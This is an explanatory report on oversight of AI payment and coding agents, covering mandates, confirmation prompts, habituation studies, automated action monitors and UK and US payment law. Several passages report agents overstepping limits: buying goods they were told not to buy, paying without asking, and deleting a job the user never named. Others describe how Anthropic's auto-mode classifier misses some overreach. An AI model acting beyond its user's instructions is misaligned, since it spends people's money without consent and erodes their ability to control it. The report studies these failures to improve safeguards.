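AP2 covers withdrawal in much less detail. It recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates and receive notifications, but it defines no message to tell a merchant or payment firm that the user has withdrawn a mandate. If the user writes "actually, leave it" and the agent misses the message, the mandate remains valid until it expires. A bank could fix this by letting users cancel mandates in its app and checking for cancellations before each payment.

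Many other permission systems lack a clear way to withdraw permission. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Commercial agents generally did better, but the researchers found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke an old session's access to a folder.

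### What a signed approval proves

A signed record can prove what the screen showed, but not that the user understood it or still wants the payment. AP2 describes its mandates as evidence of what the user and each firm "saw". A user who taps Approve without noticing that the account number is wrong leaves the same record as one who checks every digit.

Even accurate records may not show whether a payment matched the user's request. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines telling an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Each record is correct, but none connects the charge to the task. The retailer may have relied on a general permission that the user gave weeks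 earlier.

Supporters of signed records can reply that no payment system proves that the payer understood what they approved, and neither does a handwritten signature. A signed record can still show whether the screen named the right Sam, whether the assistant exceeded its limits and whether anyone changed the amount after approval. That would help settle a dispute, regardless of who legally bears the loss.

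Luitel's proposal would also prevent some mistakes. The agent's provider would turn the request into limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", which the user would approve before the agent starts. Other companies' systems would then check each action against those limits, so the retailer would refuse the order for the shirt. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents that act for users to keep records of what they do, but Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a verifiable link across all the companies involved.

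The reply is convincing for disputes and for purchases the user never authorized. It is weaker when the user has changed their mind, because even a perfect record of Wednesday's approval doesn't include Sunday's message. When a user withdraws an approval, the bank should record the withdrawal under the same order number, and it should check for one just before it sends the money. If the user had written "actually, leave it" on Friday afternoon and confirmed that it meant "do not pay", the bank could have cancelled Wednesday's approval along with the order, and the assistant could not have used that approval again.

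## How people respond to confirmation requests

Asking the user to confirm a payment helps only if they notice when something is wrong. The earlier cost rule used d for the chance that they notice, and its main example set d at 60%. In experiments where people approved an AI agent's actions, they caught from about 5% to 76% of the bad ones.

### Slips and mistakes

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason divided human errors into slips and mistakes. In a slip, the person has the right goal but does the wrong thing, such as pouring milk into a coffee and then putting the cup in the fridge. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the goal or plan is wrong. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) points out that the same action can be a slip or a mistake, depending on whether the person did it on purpose.

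Whether a confirmation catches an error can depend on whether the user expects it. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman imagines trying to type a capital W and pressing the shortcut that closes the window instead. A box asking whether to close the window surprises him, so he cancels. In his second example, he means to close a window of temporary notes, but a different window is active. He expects the box this time, so he accepts it without reading it and loses his work.

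Payments can go wrong in both ways, and in two others that involve no error by the user:

| What went wrong | Example | Would a confirmation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip by the user | The user types £9,000 instead of £900. | Probably, because the user expects to see £900. |
| Mistake by the user | The user sends £900, not knowing that the rent is now £950. | Rarely, because the screen matches the user's plan. |
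| Error by the assistant | The assistant picks the friend called Sam Rivera. | Yes, if the screen shows which Sam it is and the user reads it. |
| Change of mind | The user approves the rent on Monday and no longer wants to pay by Sunday. | Not on Monday. |

People who pay a fraudster have usually made a mistake in Norman's sense. They want to send this amount to this account, and the confirmation shows them that. The Payment Systems Regulator describes scammers who told victims why the name on the account would not match, which removed the surprise that makes a warning useful. A warning is more likely to work if it includes something the victim doesn't know, for example that their last twelve rent payments went to a different account.

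Users can approve a payment by mistake because they are used to approving similar ones. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) describes the capture error, in which a familiar action takes over from a similar but less familiar one. Norman gives the example of someone who sets out for the fish shop but follows the usual route home and arrives without any fish. Similarly, a user who approves a £900 rent payment every month could approve one for £950 without noticing the difference. Norman also notes that experienced people make more slips than beginners because they act with less conscious attention. Users may therefore be more likely to approve a wrong rent payment after ten years of using an app than in their first month.

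### Undo instead of warnings

Some designers would remove most confirmations. In *Never Use a Warning When You Mean Undo* (A List Apart), Aza Raskin argues that after enough repetition, closing a document and clicking "Okay" become a single gesture, so users realise they wanted to keep a document only after it is gone. His father Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, made the same observation earlier, according to Salon (2000).

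Aza Raskin recommends carrying out a command at once and offering to undo it, as Gmail does when someone deletes an email, instead of showing a warning first. He argues that making a warning more noticeable only makes people want to get rid of it faster. Forcing people to type something stops them from confirming out of habit, but it directs their attention to the typing. In the game Guild Wars, for example, players must type a character's name to delete it, and he thinks they will concentrate on the spelling and not on whether they want to lose the character.

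Undo works well for documents because the software keeps a copy and nobody else has to agree to restore it. A bank can offer the same for a scheduled payment until the cut-off, and for an instant payment if it holds the money briefly, as Monzo does. Once the cut-off or hold has passed, an "undo" button could only send the recipient a request to return the money.

Undo also works only if the user notices the error in time. People often notice a slip within seconds, but someone who has paid a fraudster may not find out for weeks. Undo is the better protection against slips while the bank still has the money, but payments that can't be reversed also need a check beforehand.

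### How quickly people tune out warnings

Raskin's argument depends on habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt as people see it repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues at Brigham Young University measured it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain as a sign of activity. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, they found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, and kept dropping after that. People seem to look less closely at a warning as early as the second time they see it.

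The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which looks different each time it appears. In two experiments, one using fMRI and one tracking mouse movements, people habituated to it much less than to an ordinary warning.

Those experiments took place in single sessions. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) followed people for five days, using eye tracking as well as fMRI. The changing warning kept its advantage throughout. Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018) quotes the researchers as saying that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to stop the decline over the week. Four versions of the warning were enough to sustain attention.

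Less brain activity doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions, so a field experiment on people's behavior is more useful. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports one that recorded whether people heeded permission warnings over three weeks. Adherence to the ordinary warnings fell substantially. Adherence to warnings that changed appearance fell much more slowly and was still high at the end.

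A security warning mostly has to make people stop, but a payment confirmation also has to let them find the payee, amount and date quickly. Moving these details around would make them harder to find. It could also help scammers, since a fake screen is harder to recognise if the real one keeps changing. Changing the colour or the wording of the heading would be safer than changing the layout.

Some warnings still work despite habituation. For *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 33% of warnings about a website's encryption in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Users were most likely to ignore the most common type of encryption error, which Akhawe and Felt took as a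 sign of fatigue.

The difference between the browsers suggests that design matters, but it doesn't show which feature made the difference. Firefox required more clicks to continue, and it also remembered users' earlier exceptions, so they saw fewer repeated warnings. The data came from ordinary browsing, so they are still good evidence that most people will stop for a serious warning, at least if they rarely see one.

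Doctors see safety alerts often, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts in hospital ordering systems. Many overrides were reasonable because the alert did not matter for that patient. Similarly, if an assistant asked users to confirm every £4 coffee, nearly all their approvals would be correct.

### The testers who approved dangerous commands

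Anthropic ran the largest recent experiment on AI approvals. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and used to ask permission for many of these steps. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default for most plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks each action and blocks risky ones, so the user sees far fewer prompts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

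The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate did not change with session length.

Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943, or 89.6%.

There are several reasons not to apply these figures directly to payments:

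- Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and it chose both the test and the commands.
- The testers were working in a practice environment and had no money or files of their own at stake, so they had less reason to be careful.
- The commands were visibly dangerous, which suits an automated check. A £900 payment to the wrong Sam Rivera looks ordinary.
- Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Habituation may therefore explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

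The first two limits probably make people look worse at catching problems than they would be when paying their own rent. The third has the opposite effect, because people who miss an obviously dangerous command could easily miss one wrong digit in an account number.

Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task. People may read plans more carefully because each one groups many steps into one decision. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one often means asking for a different approach, while most single prompts are for harmless steps that deserve approval.

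Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Many users in the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues had also let the agent act without asking. A bank that asks too often might likewise lead its customers to choose whichever setting stops the questions.

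Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions from accounts that agreed to share data.

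### What an automated check can catch

A payment assistant could use a similar check to review every payment and ask the user only about suspicious ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an early version worked. The checking model received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't talk it into approving something. A fast first stage flagged actions that might be dangerous, and a slower second stage examined them in more detail.

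One of its examples is much like the problem of the two Sam Riveras. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched for jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The check is designed to block this because the user never said which job to cancel.

The check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from ordinary work by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

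If the user approved a £900 payment to Sam last month, the check might also accept this month's payment, even if the user has since moved out. This is a worrying weakness for payments, where most disputes would be about consent.

Checking a payment against the user's messages and records cannot detect a change of mind that the user has kept private. If the user writes "make it next Monday" on Wednesday, the check could catch a payment still due on Friday. But if the user decides on Saturday not to pay and tells nobody, the payment still matches every message and record. The assistant therefore has to give the user a convenient chance to say they have changed their mind.

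Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In late October, it began extending auto mode to most of its Claude apps, so many more people will rely on automated checks outside programming.

### Purchases that nobody asked for

The testers were professionals reviewing commands, but most people who use a payment assistant won't be professionals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, an airport trip and some purchases. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks and included adding $12 travel insurance and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

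Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| An AI model, which asks the user about some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people more careful. The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people approved 46.1% of them, compared with 40.3% when they had to decide on every action. The difference is small and may be due to chance. Habituation may be too weak to matter in a session this short.

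The standing rules did worst. People chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The reason isn't clear, but people who had just set their own rules may have assumed that any action they were asked about was more or less acceptable.

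Approving an unrequested action isn't always an error. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, people who decided on every action approved 32% of the unrequested ones, and people with standing rules approved 61% of those they saw. But about a third of the people asked about every action bought the insurance, and about a third bought the lounge pass. The exact differences between groups are uncertain because no real money was involved and Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later instead of assigning everyone at random.

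People in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control. A bank therefore can't judge its confirmations by asking customers whether they feel in control.

Together with the study by Hossain and colleagues, these experiments give very different values for d. The last column uses the earlier assumptions that 1% of payments are unwanted and that a question costs 20p:

| Experiment | Bad requests among those shown | Share caught (d) | Smallest payment worth asking about |
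|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all testers | One per session | 13.6% | £147 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | One per session | About 5% | £400 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | £44 |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence shown | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | £26 |
| Yan, user decides everything | 7 of 18 | 59.7% | £34 |

People caught the largest share of bad requests in the experiments where such requests were common. If that explains the difference, real payments will be closer to the Anthropic results, because unwanted payments are rare. But the experiments also used different tasks, screens and people, so they can't show whether frequency was the cause. Asking about a £900 payment would be worthwhile even if users caught only 5% of unwanted payments, but they would still approve the other 95%.

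### A simulation of tired reviewers

If people become less careful with every question, asking more often could let more harmful actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulated reviewer whose reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of requests reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before tiring. After that, reliability falls by s with each further request until it reaches the minimum, r_min. Turan set s to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, half at the 50th request, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

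Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them difficult to judge. An AI model gave each action a risk score, and the software asked the reviewer about those that scored above a threshold. A high threshold let dangerous actions through without review, while a low one wore the reviewer out. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best threshold sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the software asked about every action.

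These numbers come from a formula that Turan chose rather than fitted to anyone's behaviour, so they are not evidence about people. Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. The simulation does show that when reviewers tire, always asking can be worse than asking selectively, and that the best number of questions depends on the reviewer's capacity.

The human studies suggest that the formula is wrong in two ways. Under the formula, a fresh reviewer catches everything, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in a session. The formula also leaves out recovery, although attention partly recovered overnight in the five-day imaging study. Someone who approves five payments a week is unlikely to become exhausted in Turan's sense. They are more likely to habituate slowly to a rent screen they see every month.

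### What users say about their own approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.
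- 76.6% look more closely when the agent wants to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected.

Survey respondents could choose more than one answer. They were volunteers describing their own habits, and they may well have overestimated how careful they were, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers noticed. One interviewee said they worried about permissions at first, but then kept seeing the same kinds of request: "So after that, I stopped caring". Other interviewees blamed deadlines.

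The answers suggest that people give their attention mainly to requests that look risky or unusual. An assistant could help by making unusual payments stand out. For example, if this month's rent is £50 more than last month's, the confirmation should start with the increase.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. A user who has approved the rent twelve times may want it paid automatically, or may have been in a hurry each time. The assistant can offer to set up a mandate after the twelfth approval, but it shouldn't create one by itself.

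A refusal can be just as easy to misread. One interviewee rejected several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Similarly, a user who rejects a £900 payment to Sam from their current account might want the assistant to use their savings, or might not want to pay Sam at all. Buttons such as "Use another account" and "Don't pay Sam" would let the user specify which they meant.

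### Which design changes have evidence behind them

| Change | Evidence | How far it supports the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ask less often | Testers caught less after 50 prompts, but Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with 18. | Good reason to avoid very long runs of prompts, little for small cuts |
| Group decisions into a plan | Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single prompts. | Suggestive, because plans also give users more to reject |
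| Vary the appearance | Imaging, mouse-tracking and a three-week field experiment all found less habituation. | The strongest evidence, but from security warnings |
| Show the consequence | Hossain and colleagues' participants approved fewer unsafe requests. | Promising, but from one small study |
| Make the user type something | Raskin's argument that people concentrate on the typing. | Argument only |
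| Delay the payment | Many Monzo customers undo transfers in the seconds after approving them. | Good for holding a payment after approval, argument only for making users wait before approving |

Showing more information also increases people's workload. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people answered 81.7% of the comprehension questions correctly when they saw the consequence, compared with 57.1% with the short description. But their average workload score was 43.0 out of 100, compared with 27.3, which is another reason to keep screens that show the consequence for large payments.

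Grouping payments into one confirmation request makes most sense when the payments affect each other. A weekly list showing Friday's rent next to Monday's would make a double payment obvious. But one tap on "Approve all" could let a bad payment through with nine good ones. The user should be able to remove a single payment from the list, and a new payee should still require a separate confirmation.

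Typed entry may work better than Raskin suggests if the user isn't simply copying. For a large payment, the bank could ask the user to type the amount before the screen shows it, then compare the typed amount with the one the assistant entered. If the assistant had changed £900 to £9,000, the amounts would differ even if the user wasn't paying much attention. This check would not help if the user wrongly believed the rent was still £900, and it would be annoying for small payments. It is also based on argument rather than evidence, so a bank should test it before relying on it.

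For the rent, the best-supported approach is to ask rarely, put any change at the top and keep the payment cancellable for as long as possible. A user who sees "£50 more than last month" or "new account number" has a specific change to respond to. If nothing has changed, the reminder suggested earlier is enough, perhaps with the line "Reply STOP if you no longer want to pay Sam".

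## Legal rights to stop, correct or recover a payment

The earlier cut-offs come from banks' help pages, but the law also sets deadlines. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* sets them in the UK. Banks can agree stricter terms with larger businesses, but with consumers only for payment methods limited to small amounts. According to their *Explanatory Note*, the regulations put part of PSD2, the EU's 2015 payments directive, into UK law, so the basic deadlines are the same in the EU. In the US, consumers' rights come mainly from Regulation E, the federal rules on electronic transfers.

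| Payment | Last moment to cancel | If it is due on Monday 14 December |
|---|---|---|
| UK or EU transfer, to be sent now | When the bank receives the order | – |
| UK or EU transfer for a future date | End of the business day before | Friday or Sunday, depending on what counts as a business day |
| UK or EU direct debit, which the payee collects | End of the business day before | The same |
| US recurring transfer | Three business days before | Wednesday 9 December |
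| US one-off transfer within the country | No right under Regulation E | Depends on the bank |
| US transfer abroad, to be sent now | 30 minutes after paying, unless the recipient already has the money | – |
| US transfer abroad, scheduled at least three business days ahead | Three business days before | Wednesday 9 December |

### Was Sunday too late to cancel the rent?

If business days run from Monday to Friday, the user's right to cancel Monday's rent ended on Friday. Sunday's message would then cancel the payment only if the bank agreed to act on it late. Sam would not have to agree, although a payee must agree to the late cancellation of a direct debit.

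However, the FCA's guidance defines a business day as any day on which the bank is open for business as required to carry out a payment. If a customer can send and receive Faster Payments online at any time, the FCA considers the bank open 24 hours a day, seven days a week. A bank can't use its terms to exclude a day that meets the definition. On this view, Sunday is a business day and the user can cancel until the end of Sunday. A clear "don't pay Sam" at 8pm that day would be in time, even though the bank's own cut-off was 6.20pm on Friday.

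This is probably the better reading for an ordinary online account, but it isn't certain. The FCA gives the example when explaining how quickly banks must make incoming money available, and does not apply it to cancellations. A bank could argue that it doesn't process scheduled payments at weekends, and under the guidance the answer does depend on the service. FCA guidance also doesn't bind courts. The FCA revised the document in May 2026, but A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates payments and e-money approach document* (2026) describes changes only to the rules on safeguarding money and ending contracts.

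A payer who cancels in time also withdraws consent. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment without consent is unauthorized, and the bank must refund it by the end of the business day after the bank learns of the problem. The bank must also restore the account to the state it would have been in without the payment, which should include refunding any overdraft fee the payment caused.

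An assistant that finds the cancel button disabled on Sunday evening therefore shouldn't tell the user they have lost the right to cancel. It should find out what "leave it" means, send the bank a cancellation request before midnight and keep a timestamped copy. If the bank sends the £900 anyway, the user has a good argument for a refund. They may still owe Sam the rent, but the FCA treats a withdrawal of consent as valid whether or not the payer owes the money.

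The user may have less time to cancel if the assistant belongs to a company other than the bank. A payment initiation service is a regulated firm that orders payments from a customer's account at a bank. The payer can't revoke such an order after consenting to the service initiating it. Read literally, this rule could mean that a user who scheduled the rent through an outside assistant lost the right to cancel it on the first Monday, when they consented. The separate rule for future-dated payments suggests that the user could still cancel, and it is unclear from the regulations which rule prevails. A payment initiation service must not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the user's payment. It could move the rent to Monday if the user asked, but not on its own initiative because the account balance was low.

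The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive, PSD3, and a Payment Services Regulation that will apply directly in every member state. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its first-reading position on both by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The European Parliament still has to complete its part. In *Payments in 2027*, a blog post for the payment company MMG, Ines (2026) expects the reform late in 2027. The PSD2 deadlines remain in force until the new rules apply.

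### Stopping a payment in the US

American tenants usually have to act earlier. They can stop a "preauthorized" transfer by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due, according to *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E* defines "preauthorized" as recurring at substantially regular intervals, which includes a monthly rent payment but not a single payment scheduled for next Monday.

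The tenant can give this notice by phone, and the bank must honour it. But the bank may ask for written confirmation within 14 days, and the stop order lapses if the tenant doesn't provide it. If a tenant tells the bank's voice assistant to stop all future rent payments and ignores the request to confirm in writing, the bank would stop Monday's payment but could send next month's. The assistant should therefore mention the requirement straight away and help the tenant send the confirmation.

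Regulation E also requires written notice at least ten days before a recurring transfer if the amount will differ from the last one. A tenant whose rent is rising from $900 to $950 should learn of the increase in time to stop the payment.

Transfers abroad have their own rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.34 Procedures for cancellation and refund of remittance transfers* gives the sender 30 minutes after paying to cancel. The request must identify the sender and the transfer, and the recipient must not yet have the money. The provider then has three business days to refund everything, including fees. A request to the provider's agent counts as a request to the provider, but nothing suggests that a request to the sender's own assistant does.

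If the sender schedules the transfer at least three business days ahead, the deadline to cancel is three business days before it is due, even for a single payment. In one official example in CFPB's *§ 1005.36 Transfers scheduled before the date of transfer*, a sender asks on 1 March for a transfer on 15 March, but the provider requires the sender to confirm on 14 March. The transfer then doesn't count as scheduled, so the 30-minute rule applies instead. The sender can stop the transfer by not confirming it, but a sender who confirms on 14 March and changes their mind the next day is probably too late.

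When a sender cancels one of a series of transfers abroad, the provider must assume they mean all future transfers unless they say otherwise. This is the opposite of the earlier suggestion to stop the next payment and ask about the rest. An assistant that passes on "cancel the payment to Mum" without adding "only this month's" could end the whole series.

### When the assistant goes beyond its instructions

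Under US law, the customer's position depends heavily on how the assistant paid. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by a law firm that represents many fintech companies, compares three sets of rules:

| Payment | Main rule | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer bank transfer or debit card | Regulation E presumes that the consumer authorized the payment if they gave the agent their credentials, even if it exceeded its instructions. | The consumer |
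| Consumer credit card | Under Regulation Z, the agent needs actual, implied or apparent authority. The consumer can also dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. | Often the merchant |
| Business payment order or wire transfer | Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the order binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. | The business |

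Regulation E's exception covers a "person" to whom the consumer gave an access device, such as a card or code. Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue*, an unsigned web article, points out that it is unclear whether an AI agent is such a person. A bank could argue that the person is the company running the agent. Goodwin regards the consumer's responsibility towards the bank as largely settled, whether the third party is human or AI.

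The presumption doesn't fit a bank's own assistant very well, because the customer hasn't given their credentials to anyone. If the assistant sends the rent to the wrong Sam, an American customer could report it as an incorrect transfer, which Regulation E treats as an error that the bank must investigate. The bank would have a good defence if the customer had approved a screen that clearly named the wrong Sam.

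Credit cards give consumers stronger grounds than debit cards to dispute a purchase. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a payment can count as authorized even if an agent exceeded its instructions, provided the customer's conduct made the agent look authorized. A shop that receives an order from a customer's logged-in account has no obvious reason to doubt it. But the customer may still be able to dispute the goods. When Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler's $31.43 eggs by credit card without asking, he could have refused the delivery and challenged the charge.

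Article 4A protects the payer least of the three. Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent the key that its bank uses to verify orders, and the agent pays a supplier $90,000 instead of $9,000. If the bank checked the key as agreed, the company probably can't recover the difference from the bank. It would have to ask the supplier or the agent's provider for the money.

UK law puts more of the burden on the bank. A payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, or to a series that includes it, in the way agreed with the bank. If the payer denies authorizing a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly and that no fault in its service affected the payment. A record that someone used the payer's credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove authorization. A signed mandate or an approval code tied to the payee and amount would strengthen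 the bank's evidence, but neither would show that the user still consented after Wednesday's message.

The three ways in which the rent could go wrong would probably lead to different results in the UK:

- The assistant picks the friend called Sam Rivera, and the user approves a screen showing the friend's account. The user authorized the payment. If the bank followed the account number it received, the law treats the payment as correctly made, though the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money.
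- The bank's assistant receives "make it next Monday" on Wednesday but leaves Friday's order unchanged. The user can argue that they withdrew consent to Friday's payment in time, by telling the bank through its own service. The bank may reply that its terms require changes to be made on a particular screen.
- The user decides on Saturday not to pay and tells nobody. The payment is authorized.

Giving a passcode to an outside assistant is risky in the UK too. If a card or similar device is lost, stolen or misused, the customer usually pays at most £35 towards the unauthorized payments that follow. But a customer who was grossly negligent with their security details can be liable for the whole loss. The bank has to provide evidence of the negligence, and it might cite the shared passcode.

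A customer who gives standing permission for purchases can also claim a refund if the shop initiated the payment, the permission didn't give an exact amount, and the charge was higher than the customer could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to ask. A customer who told an assistant to "buy groceries when we run low" and was charged £300 might succeed, but one who had set a £300 limit probably would not.

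### Telling the bank that the assistant may no longer pay

Under Regulation E, the presumption against the consumer ends once the consumer notifies the bank that the agent's transfers are no longer authorized. Telling an outside assistant to stop, uninstalling it or complaining to its developer does not count as notice to the bank. The notice applies only to later payments, so a user who discovers an unwanted transfer on Monday can't make it unauthorized by writing to the bank on Tuesday.

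Withdrawing the assistant's authority is different from stopping a payment. If an American tenant tells the bank, "My assistant may no longer make transfers," the bank may still send rent that the tenant already scheduled. If the tenant says only, "Stop Monday's rent," the assistant remains authorized and could order the payment again. A user who no longer trusts the assistant should give both instructions and change any passwords it has access to.

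In the UK, once a customer tells their bank about a lost card or unauthorized use, they aren't liable for later unauthorized payments unless they acted fraudulently. They must report a problem without undue delay after noticing it, and no later than 13 months after the payment. A customer can also withdraw consent to a whole series of payments, which makes any later ones unauthorized. For direct debits and recurring card payments, the FCA recommends that banks advise customers to tell the payee too, but banks can't make this a condition of withdrawing consent.

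Giving notice should be simpler through the bank's own assistant, because a message to the assistant is already a message to the bank. If the bank wants customers to use another channel, the assistant should tell them so and pass the message on. Otherwise, customers may reasonably believe they have given notice when the bank thinks they haven't.

### Errors in dealing with a computer

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, may let a person cancel a transaction that resulted from a mistake they made while dealing with another party's "electronic agent". An electronic agent is a program that acts without a human reviewing each step, such as an online shop's ordering system.

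Suppose a customer means to order one concert ticket but types 11, and the shop's system charges for 11 without showing a summary. Under section 10, the customer can escape the order if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The customer must notify the shop promptly after discovering the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the tickets, and not have used or benefited from them. If the system had shown "11 tickets, $990" with a button to go back, section 10 would not help, although the ordinary law on mistakes still might.

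This rule poorly fits mistakes made by a user's own assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* describes it as covering an individual's error in dealing with the electronic agent "of another person". If a user asks for one ticket and their assistant orders 11, the assistant made the error, and the user dealt only with their own agent, not the shop's. Other parts of UETA allow an electronic agent to form a contract on a person's behalf, so the shop can argue that the order binds the user.

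If the user typed 11 by mistake and the assistant gave no chance to correct it, the user could argue with some merit that the assistant is the electronic agent of the company that runs it. Section 10 would then help the user against that company, but the ticket shop could still treat the order as valid.

A bank's assistant fits section 10 of UETA most closely, because it clearly belongs to a party other than the customer. A customer who types $9,000 instead of $900 and never sees a confirmation has made the kind of error that section describes. But UETA doesn't apply to payment orders governed by Article 4A, and cancelling an instruction to the bank doesn't take the money back from the recipient.

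The rule also leaves a gap when two programs deal with each other. A shop may provide an opportunity to correct the order by showing a full summary with an option to go back, but if only the assistant sees the summary, no human can use that opportunity. This is a reason for assistants to show the user the shop's final summary before paying for anything expensive.

### What networks and regulators did in 2026

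Visa's rules require a company that provides agentic payments to register with Visa. According to Goodwin, the company must authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records of the transaction. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. Following these rules probably protects a company from network penalties, but the user can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

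The rules help most when the instruction was specific. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all of the user's stated requirements but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never mentioned connection times, but wouldn't want a ticket they can't use. Even a perfect record of the request wouldn't settle whether they had authorized that flight.

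American Express is the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November. The chief executive of an identity company told Kiplinger that banks otherwise consider such purchases the customer's responsibility. But at the Money 20/20 conference, JPMorgan Chase's head of merchant services told Payments Dive that "the rules here are not fully formed yet".

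ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November, requires the user to approve every purchase and keeps existing card dispute rights. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) expects this approval step to disappear and argues that nobody has settled who pays when an agent stays within its budget but buys the wrong thing.

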